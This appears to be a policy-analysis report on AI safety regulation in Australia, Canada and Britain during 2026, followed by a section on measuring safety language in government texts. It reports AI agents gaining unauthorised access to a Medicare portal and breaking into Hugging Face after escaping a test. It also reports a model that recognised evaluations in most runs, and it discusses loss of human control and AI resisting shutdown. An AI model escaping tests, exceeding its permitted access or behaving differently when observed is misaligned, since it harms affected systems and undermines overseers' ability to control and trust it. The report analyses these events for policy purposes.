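In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

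The delay in reporting was therefore at least as serious as the intrusion. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's response. Australian agencies had good procedures for hostile hackers, but these were not designed for an AI system that did something its developer had not intended. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they were too slow to consider what it meant for policy.

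By 25 September ministers were considering compulsory reporting of such breaches in the law planned for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. He said that staff could now stop a model's training if the model used the internet in ways it was not supposed to. He also supported a duty to report similar incidents.

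Parliament had set up the committee in August, before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach, and most of its original agenda was about productivity, adoption and skills. On 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice that focused much more on safety. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) lists the committee's requests, which included placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

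The committee was bipartisan, and its co-chair, Jonno Duniam, was a Liberal senator. His party had complained about bureaucracy in July but was now helping to ask for more supervision. This change of position may have been shallow. Duniam's quoted remarks to reporters were about paying Australian artists, and one senator was worried that the government had interfered with the letter, as The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported. Still, the Coalition could easily have used the letter to defend light regulation but did not.

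### Australia's plan for frontier developers

On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for AI safety and binding duties on all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to let independent testers evaluate their models, keep the models secure throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would have to publish their safety frameworks. The regulator could impose "significant" penalties, and the safety institute would do the technical assessments.

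The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach. Some are easy to accept because they ask ministers only to "consider" a measure. These measures include criminal penalties for the worst failures to follow the rules and a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no existing law.

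The November plan differs from the law Australia had shelved. It covers a few developers and deals with security, testing and incidents, much like the bill Labour promised in Britain. Husic's guardrails for high-risk uses were largely about how companies used AI on people, for example in hiring or lending, and they did not return as a package.

The breach seems to explain why Australia's plans came to cover frontier safety as well as data centres and copyright. It did not start the country's return to regulation, because Albanese had already decided on some mandatory standards in July. Ministers could add to those plans fairly easily because they had an office drafting standards and a date for legislation. British ministers had no frontier AI bill under way that an incident could have made tougher.

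The safety institute now had a role in a planned law. The government had given no sign in December 2025 that it intended this, though in hindsight the institute looks like preparation for it. The new job is much bigger than the old one. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would carry out the tests: "Where are those people in the plan?" The institute was set up with A$29.9 million and will need either more money or outside evaluators.

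Australia, like Britain, would face the problem that the developers are foreign. Its best way to put pressure on them may be through its land and electricity. Albanese had argued in July that AI companies need somewhere to build, which lets Australia "set the terms", and the review recommended encouraging frontier companies to do research and training in the country to "maximise leverage". This could work, but a government that has attracted a huge data centre also has something to lose if it threatens the owner with a fine.

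The committee's final report in late November made more than 40 recommendations, including one for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It also supported the safety regulator that Albanese had announced, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. None of this was law by early December 2026, and the legislation was still due in early 2027.

### Canada's nearest equivalent

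Canada's closest counterpart to the Australian plan is Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, but it deals with a different danger, harm from AI chatbots. It would require the companies behind them to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for users in crisis, including those involving self-harm and violence, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the campaign group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effect would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wanted Ottawa to go further on chatbots that flatter their users, according to Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026).

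A chatbot law protects people who talk to a finished product, so it would do little about an agent that breaks into a government database during training, which can happen without any Canadian user being involved. AIDA's duties for general-purpose systems came closer to addressing that problem, although Champagne drafted them in 2023, before such agents were much of a concern.

Solomon was still mainly promoting adoption that summer. In an interview with Nichols (2026), *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI*, he described AI as a foundational technology and argued for Canadian alternatives to foreign digital services. By September he was talking about safety. CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that he had talked with his G7 counterparts about an international organisation to tackle AI safety. These talks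 followed Carney's conversations with other leaders, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

In November the minister voiced concern about the "frontier of AI" and called Canadians' safety "our number one priority" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). Seventeen months earlier he had promised less emphasis on warnings. An international organisation would address his earlier objection that Canada can't regulate alone, but it would take years to build. Until then, the Canadian institute would still depend on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

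## Britain's return to safety language in autumn 2026

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. But on 30 November he told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that countries had to agree to keep humans in control of AI. If Labour had retreated far from AI safety, this return should have been difficult, because ministers would have had to rebuild lost expertise, find new money and win over colleagues who had spent two years promising growth.

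Burnham took only about four months to return to safety language. This is evidence against a deep retreat from safety, but it is weaker than it looks. The events of that summer and autumn were alarming enough to move even a government that had lost interest in safety, and spending and legislation are a harder test of commitment than speeches.

### Escaped agents, resignations and worried voters

Pressure on ministers began in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. On 4 September, three days after Anthropic released a model the Institute had not tested, Chi Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough.

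Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who had written Labour's growth plan for AI. He had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest".

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes reports, by early October, of AI agents from American laboratories attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Ministers could not treat these attacks as speculation about future models. The government announced an "agentic AI incident response capability" for cases in which agents do things their operators never intended, according to Rough's House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (2026).

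Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over AI companies' failure to "act responsibly" and warned that AI could kill everybody by the end of the decade. On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs they had left over safety. The MPs put this evidence directly to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

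Voters had been worried for longer. *UK Compass*, a 2026 polling report, found that 74 percent of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 59 percent were concerned about its effect on mental wellbeing and 57 percent about its effect on personal freedom. A law on testing unreleased models would do little about these worries. Ministers had not acted on earlier polls that found large majorities for regulation, so the break-ins and resignations probably did more than public opinion to change the government's tone.

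### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI with greater intellectual abilities than humans. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating it in Britain.

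He told the Commons that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. He said such a system would be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, and that one built in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

The bill's purpose closely matches that of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by the campaign group ControlAI that would also create powers to monitor and control development. Backbenchers have no civil servants to draft their bills, so campaigners often help.

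On 11 September, ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking Burnham to support the ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, among the signatories. John McDonnell from the Labour left and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, also signed, as did politicians from the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. Fewer people signed the letter than had joined ControlAI's call for binding rules nine months earlier, but the earlier call was much milder.

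The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. One reasonable objection is that a court would need a way to decide when a system had become superintelligent, and no accepted test exists. Another is that the companies most likely to build such a system are mainly in the United States and China. Supporters could answer that Britain would find it easier to ask other countries for a ban if it had already adopted one.

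The Commons had set the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. Bills like Sobel's come after other private members' bills on such Fridays, and if time runs out, a single MP can usually block one by objecting. Without the government's support, the bill had almost no chance of becoming law, and Britain still had no ban on superintelligence in early December.

Burnham came closer to meeting the signatories' other request, that he use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. Later that month he promised the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and work towards a "new global code". It is unclear whether the letter influenced him, since an international code would also let him respond to the pressure without passing a law.

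### The human rights committee's bill

Six days after introducing his own bill, Sobel called for a very different one as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mostly about systems already in use. Its examples include prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason, and facial recognition cameras used in public without people's consent.

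The committee wanted a new regulator and a dedicated AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to their risk, with strong sanctions. The bill would also put responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent harm, because powerful developers have too much freedom to pass their liability on to the firms that use their systems. Conservative ministers had illustrated this problem with their invented accountancy firm in February 2024, and the problem remained two and a half years later.

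Six of the committee's 12 members were Labour, three were Conservatives, two were Liberal Democrats, and one, Lord Alton, sits without a party. The committee opened its inquiry in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face break-in, so its report can't simply be a reaction to the events of summer 2026. The committee thought the government had focused on growth, although it had done important work on some risks, "especially around national security". This fits the history of the Institute, which lowered the priority of bias but not of weapons.

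By mid-September politicians were using "AI bill" for at least five proposals: Labour's original pledge, Kyle's comprehensive version, Lord Holmes's bill, Sobel's ban and the human rights committee's bill. Ministers could reject Sobel's ban as too extreme and the committee's bill as too broad, and say little about the narrow law on frontier developers promised in their own manifesto.

### Narayan's "doomerism" and the factory inspectors

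At the Labour conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Breese reports that owners can sue a developer who trains a model on their material without a licence, but the law does not ban training, and a developer with enough licensed material can go ahead. Clifford's plan had recommended looser copyright rules and far more computing power, so Narayan was relying for safety on two obstacles that his government's growth plan had set out to remove.

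On 1 October Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). He wanted the government to find a middle ground between doomerism and its optimistic opposite, "boomerism".

Narayan sounded more worried on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority". He said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but did not specify any legislation. He also argued that no country could deal with the problem alone, because developers were openly distributing increasingly capable models.

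Narayan compared the Institute to the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, which started modestly with four inspectors. Earlier laws had failed to protect children in the mills because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for expertise, but the Institute's staff lack the legal right to enter that the inspectors had, and have to be invited into a laboratory.

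The next day senior officials gave evidence to Liam Byrne's committee. Byrne said they had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

### A new clause in the cyber security bill

Ministers had begun to act in mid-October, when they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a bill that toughens the rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run tests themselves. A company that refused could face sanctions.

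The powers would apply through the supply chain. If an electricity company relied on an AI model, for example, the government could treat the model and its developer as critical suppliers to an essential service. Britain would then have legal powers over some frontier developers for the first time.

But this route has limits. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so no British electricity company could have been using it. The Institute specialises in testing models before release, before anyone depends on them. The usefulness of this route would depend largely on whether ministers could use a company's older products as grounds for inspecting its new ones.

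In a comment piece, Smith objected to how the government had introduced the clause. Ministers had proposed it at the last stage when members could make substantial changes, so Parliament would probably have one day to examine it. The complaint is fair, given how much discretion the power allows. The government could also have avoided it, since Labour had promised in July 2024 to consult on the subject.

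Her second objection was that regulation delays access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. The figures only weakly support her case. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7 percent must have other causes, and the EU, which had such a law, was only four percentage points higher. Even so, a delay of a few months matters more when companies need the newest models to find flaws in their software before attackers do.

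On 30 November, the government said that it "will pass" the bill, which was not yet law. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) summarises the bill's main provisions, including a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but leaves out the clause on AI developers. The omission is surprising because only that clause would have given legal force to the independent checks Burnham was calling for that day. Ministers may not have wanted to advertise new powers over American companies while asking Washington for an agreement.

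### *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It begins with the economic case for AI, using the kind of estimates Clifford had used. AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But the MPs thought businesses and the public would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it, and that agents breaking into government systems had damaged that trust.

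The MPs found that Britain had no legal framework for frontier AI safety, and listed ten gaps.

| Gap | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Nobody has decided how dangerous a model must be before it is too dangerous to release |
| Statutory powers for model access | The Institute can ask for a model but can't demand it |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Companies can vouch for their own models |
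| Controls on internal use, training and containment | A company can run a powerful unreleased model on its own systems without outside checks |
| Evidence of safety before release | A developer does not have to show that a model is safe |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A company can keep quiet about a dangerous failure |
| Power to stop | Ministers can't restrict or halt the deployment of a frontier model |
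| Safeguards for irreversible release | Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it |
| Liability and redress | People harmed by AI may struggle to find out who is responsible |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff who report dangers take a personal risk |

The summer's events exposed the fourth gap most clearly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a law that applied only from release would not have covered them. The eighth gap concerns Chinese developers in particular, because their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheap to adopt and hard to control afterwards. The report cites Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who has described "rogue actors" taking an interest in AI for biological weapons.

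The committee thought no single law would be enough and suggested five approaches: regulating known risks, requiring developers to prevent harm, creating digital rights, making it a crime to misuse models for harm, and seeking an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would probably stay useful longest, because a rule that names particular tests can go out of date within months, whereas a general duty would require developers to keep up with new dangers. But companies would not know exactly what the duty required until a regulator or court explained it.

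Seven of the committee's 11 members were Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat. The report's formal minutes fill a single page, which leaves little room to record contested amendments, so the members probably agreed the report without a vote. John Cooper, one of the Conservatives, had asked ministers in July about productivity and wages. By November his name was on a report that called for legal powers over model access and for mandatory incident reporting.

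MPs from the three largest parties at the last election agreed on a detailed programme in about a month, counting from the evidence session on 13 October. Ministers had not managed even a consultation in more than two years. The MPs' agreement does not make the recommendations Conservative or Liberal Democrat policy, because select committees try hard to agree and their members speak for themselves. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so its answer was not due until January 2027.

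### Burnham's statement of 30 November

Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the prime minister. He had received a letter from the Institute's directors the day before and asked them to publish it. The letter was about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems building more capable AI without human involvement.

The directors wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this. In *Burnham*, Self (2026) quotes their warning that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors also wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. This is a strong argument against Narayan's earlier position that Britain could regulate quickly if things went wrong.

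They gave some evidence that the process had started. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI led 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In 85 percent of runs in the Institute's own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested. A model that can recognise a test may behave better than usual during it, so the government can't solve the problem just by paying for more tests.

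Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for other governments to adopt:

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

He hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Institute would publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December and offer its expertise to other countries. At home, Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI to promote its opportunities and manage its risks.

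Byrne noticed that his committee had already recommended much of this. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes Burnham's suggestion that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Australian MPs had asked for the same thing in October. But the guardrails were not binding, and they contained no risk thresholds, nothing on liability and no protection for whistleblowers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help.

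The speech also came a few days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced some services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Narayan then advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". Attacks like this make voters notice AI, but they are a different danger from the one in the Institute's letter. They are crimes by people with better tools, and the remedy is mostly better cyber defence.

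Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He credited Rishi Sunak with founding the Institute and said that the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that somebody needed to intervene. That made his return to safety easier than it would have been in 2025, when ministers feared that regulation would drive AI companies away. But Burnham was repeating the companies' own warnings, and he has not yet shown that he would overrule them.

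### Why international principles came first

Ministers gave several reasons for seeking an international agreement before a British AI law. Burnham wanted shared principles so that governments would be "talking the same language". Narayan pointed out that openly distributed models cross borders whatever Parliament decides. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, feared that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it passed its own testing law.

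Reynolds's argument is the most substantial. Washington had already interrupted the Institute's access once that autumn, and Britain has no frontier developer of its own. If many countries demanded the same tests, a company would find it harder to punish one of them by withholding a model.

A G20 agreement would need the support of the United States, whose representative had rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi that February. Burnham seems to have had this in mind, since he told MPs that he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from Donald Trump. China and Russia would also have to agree. Governments had signed declarations at four AI summits without producing the risk thresholds they promised in Seoul.

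The timetable was also slow. The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. Barker doubted that even this schedule would hold, because so much had changed in Burnham's first four months. Britain could draft its own law in the meantime, as Australia was doing. A bill requiring incident reports, for instance, would give the other G20 countries something concrete to copy.

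### What changed in words, money and law

The language changed greatly. In January 2025 Clifford had referred to the most significant risks of AI without naming them, whereas Burnham spent much of a parliamentary appearance on losing control of AI. His government did not give up on growth, though. Burnham told MPs that it was not "all doom", and his office's statement presents AI as a way to create jobs and improve health care.

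The Budget then committed £500 million to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Office's statement does not divide the £500 million between the three purposes, or make clear whether it includes the £120 million that the Treasury had promised the Institute in October. It would be wrong to count the whole £500 million as spending on frontier AI safety, because schools and councils would need protection from criminals even if no model ever escaped human control.

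The £120 million is the clearer evidence. It is half the £240 million previously promised to the Institute and twice what the Sovereign AI Fund got in the same announcement. Safety therefore did well in the share of new money, although the fund had started with £500 million that April.

The law changed least, and by early December no duty on frontier developers had come into force. Ministers had one power they could use, which was to make regulations on AI safety under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, particularly against harm from illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, they had not used it as of mid-October. The clause in the cyber security bill would go further, but it was not yet law.

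Burnham could reverse Labour's retreat from AI safety more quickly through funding than through law. The government had kept the Institute, so he could call on more than a hundred specialists and increase their budget straight away. But he had no frontier AI bill to revive, because work on compulsory testing had lapsed under Starmer and Burnham had abolished the department responsible for it.

### Where the parties stood by December

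The sharpest disagreement that autumn was within Labour. Among the party's committee chairs, Sobel wanted a ban on superintelligence, while Byrne and Onwurah pressed ministers over the weakness of voluntary commitments. Narayan and Reynolds defended voluntary cooperation against their own party more often than against the opposition.

The Conservatives were divided too, though more quietly. Kemi Badenoch had warned in July that Britain must not overregulate AI companies, and she had not adopted the committees' proposals as party policy. Yet Conservatives signed the superintelligence letter and sat on both committees that called for new laws. The break-ins and resignations gave the party a good opportunity to publish a detailed alternative, but it didn't. Its leaders more likely agreed with the government's caution or were undecided than kept quiet for tactical reasons.

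The Liberal Democrats were the most consistent party. Some of them signed the letter, and two sat on each committee. Charlie Maynard, who had asked in July whether the Institute should have the authority to demand models, now belonged to a committee that listed the lack of this authority as a gap in the law. Others in the party had called for statutory powers a year earlier, so Parliament moved closer in the autumn to the position they already held.

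The Scottish National Party had signatories on the letter, but neither it nor the Greens nor Reform UK had a member on either committee. Committee seats depend on party size, so the parties' absence is weak evidence of their views. Reform still had no developed public position on frontier AI. That could become important, because the *UK Compass* polling found that worried voters tend to move to Reform if they no longer trust the state to act, and to the Greens if they still do.

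Other polls show no simple split between left and right. NatCen, a research organisation, found in 2025 that people with right-wing views were more likely to think the benefits of AI outweighed their concerns. But City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*, from June 2026, reported that Labour voters were the most likely to use AI. In the same article, Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's former chief of staff, presented AI as a contest between democrats and authoritarians and "not about the left and the right".

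Commentators began to look for a political divide over AI. In October the polling company Focaldata wrote a guest post for Freedman (2026), *AI as the next political divide*. On 4 December PoliticsHome was still asking *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). So far the clearest divide was between ministers, who wanted to keep their freedom to decide, and backbenchers of several parties who wanted a law. The clause on AI developers could turn this into a party dispute if Conservative leaders decided that new powers over American companies were the overregulation Badenoch had warned about.

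## Measuring safety language in government documents

Claims that a government has demoted AI safety, or returned to it, often start from someone's impression of a speech, which one striking phrase can dominate. Two honest readers of Clifford's plan might also disagree about how much of it concerns danger. Counting words settles some of these disagreements because anyone can repeat the count, but it measures only language, the weakest of the five kinds of evidence for demotion.

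Measuring whether safety was demoted means checking whether AI risks, or measures against them, take up a smaller share of the text than before in documents of the same kind. Researchers have to choose the documents, decide what counts as dealing with risk and pick a starting date. Any of these choices can change the answer, so it is best to make them before seeing the results. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, which reports one such attempt, describes the work as "a craft that involves numerous decisions".

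### Word counts and dictionaries

The simplest measure is a term rate, the number of times a word occurs per 1,000 words of text. It allows a fair comparison between a two-page declaration and a 60-page strategy. However, it measures how often a word appears, not its meaning in context. "AI is safe" and "AI is not safe" each count as one use of "safe", and a paragraph about nerve agents adds nothing to the count for "safety" unless it contains that word.

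A dictionary here is a list of words that stand for one idea. A researcher might put "safety", "risk", "harm" and "misuse" on one list and "growth", "innovation" and "investment" on another, then divide the number of safety words in a document by the number of growth words. This ratio is closer to measuring demotion than a count of safety words alone, because demotion is a fall relative to other aims. But the ratio also falls if a government says more about growth and exactly as much about danger as before. The result also depends heavily on which words are on the lists. In Britain the hardest decision is whether "security" belongs on the safety list, because Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the Institute's name.

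### Topic models

A topic model works without a preset word list. Software groups words that tend to occur together, or sentences that resemble each other, and a person reads each group and names it. A group containing "compute", "threshold" and "systemic" would probably be about frontier models. This method can find subjects that nobody thought to look for, but the names depend on human judgement, and different settings produce different groups.

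*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) analyzes eight EU documents, including ethics guidelines from 2019, the AI Act of 2024, and the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. The BERTopic model sorted the documents' sentences into 227 clusters, about 14 percent of which were too incoherent to interpret. Two of the researchers independently named the rest, then settled their differences and arrived at 100 themes. As a check, a legal researcher coded the AI Act and one set of guidelines by hand.

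Before the AI Act, the main themes were ethical AI, data governance and risks, especially to vulnerable groups. Afterwards, they were enforcement, documentation and the duties of companies across the supply chain. Attention to risk stayed steady, while attention to the environment and the future of work declined.

This is weak evidence that the EU had not dropped risk from its AI texts by August 2025, when the study period ended. The earlier documents are advice from an expert group, while the later ones are a law and guidance on applying it, and any law would cover enforcement in more detail than an ethics guideline. The period also ended three months before the Commission proposed the omnibus.

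The next year, in a larger study called *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) added five documents from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. They hand-coded six of the 13 documents, ran BERTopic on all of them and combined the results into 157 concepts. They again found what they call a "regulatory turn" in the EU, and "accountability" was less common in the EU's later documents.

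They describe a pattern of "same terminology, different values", in which international bodies share terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" but use them to express different commitments. A dictionary-based word count would treat all these uses as the same.

### Coding passages by hand

In hand coding, people read a text instead of having software count its words, and they assign each passage to a category, often a frame. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) uses Robert Entman's definition, in which a frame makes some aspects of reality more prominent in a way that promotes a particular view of a problem, its causes, its morality or its remedy. The study gave a language model this definition and had it judge whether sentences from parliamentary speeches on AI contained a frame.

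For AI safety, the categories might be severe harm, everyday harm and growth, with some passages in more than one. Sunak's argument that safe AI would bring Britain jobs fits both safety and growth. A dictionary-based word count would show both themes, but not that he was using one to justify the other.

Hand coding also suits small and varied collections. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, considered using topic models on 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, but decided the texts were too few and too different. They instead read each one in full, along with national AI strategies. Every strategy strongly emphasised development. Attention to safety ranged from low to high and focused mostly on near-term problems such as disinformation and bias, with little on the risks of more capable systems.

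A scoring guide can make such judgements easier to compare. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents one that rates how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. The paper draws on expert interviews and text analysis. It also compares the team's own calibrated model with commercial language models, whose scores can vary with the prompt and whose assumptions are hard to see. The guide does not assess whether a policy would work.

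This measure would be good at showing that a document like Clifford's plan is mainly industrial policy. It would be worse at detecting the change from safety to security at Britain's AI Safety Institute, because it scores the two together, and a government could replace one word with the other without changing the result.

#### Agreement between coders

If only one person codes a text, readers can't tell how much the result depends on that person's judgment. Researchers usually have two people code the same passages separately and then compare their answers. The percentage of passages on which they agree is misleadingly high here, because most passages in most government documents aren't about AI safety, and coders easily agree on those.

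Suppose two coders read 100 passages and each marks ten as being about safety. If they marked them at random, they would agree on about 82 passages, nearly all of them ones that neither had marked. Agreement on 90 would therefore be only a modest improvement on chance. Both coders would have marked the same five passages, and they would have disagreed on ten others.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

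κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two coders, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low kappa usually means the categories are vague, but a high one doesn't prove they are sensible, because two people can apply a bad rule consistently.

### Studies of parliaments and parties

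None of the studies in this section measures how different parties' language on AI safety changed over time. The claim that parties on the left and right both made safety a lower priority over the same period therefore depends on the preceding sections' readings of particular speeches and laws.

The closest study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), is about jobs. It draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A broad search in several languages found 19,411 that might concern AI, and a language model classified 5,317 of these as relevant to work. The model then coded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response they wanted. The model's input did not include the speaker's party family.

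The model's judgements of relevance agreed with a human coder's at a kappa of 0.95 on 538 speeches. On another 190, which the researchers chose because they were difficult, its kappa with a second person was 0.68. Agreement on borderline cases of safety language, which are common, will probably be closer to the lower figure.

Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were about investing in AI and helping people adopt it, 21.8 percent were about regulation and restriction, 20.6 percent were about training, and 2.3 percent were about compensation for workers. Radical-left speakers called AI a threat in about nine in ten of their speeches that expressed a clear view of its effect on work, while conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right mentioned opportunity in at least 80 percent of theirs. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally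 often but still leaned towards adoption.

The social democratic result fits Labour's behaviour in Britain quite well, but it can't be applied to frontier AI. The largest subject within regulation, at 36.1 percent, was copyright and the protection of creative work and media. A party could worry a lot about writers' incomes without having a view on pre-release testing.

The statistical model also can't show whether the parties moved together. Chueri and Törnberg estimate one effect for each year and another for each party family, which means assuming that time shifted every family in the same way. Testing whether social democrats and conservatives converged or moved apart would require letting the yearly effect differ between families. There might be enough data to do this for the larger families, though the samples for some would be small.

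They also found that governing parties talked more about opportunity than opposition parties did, after allowing for party family, country and year. This complicates any British comparison, because Labour's language may have changed in July 2024 simply because it took office. The Conservatives provide a partial check, because if office explains the difference, they should have talked more about risk after they lost power. Badenoch's warning against overregulation is evidence against this, but one leader's remarks are a very small sample.

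A proper British study could follow the method of *Framing Migration* (Hale and Mahdi, 2025), which used language models to code attitudes to migrants in more than 75 years of parliamentary debates and tracked each party's tone. The parties in the American Congress moved apart. In Britain they stayed fairly close, though a gap between Labour and the Conservatives persisted, and the tone was most negative in 2025. Both parties can therefore move in the same direction while still disagreeing. A study of frontier AI would need far fewer speeches and could be finished fairly quickly.

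The data on British debates about AI are much more limited. Aiimi, a data company, counted 1,022 mentions of AI by Labour and Conservative MPs between November 2022 and May 2024, according to Startups Magazine's *Labour Government likely to usher in cautious AI policy*. The count stops before Labour took office, and a mention of AI may have nothing to do with safety.

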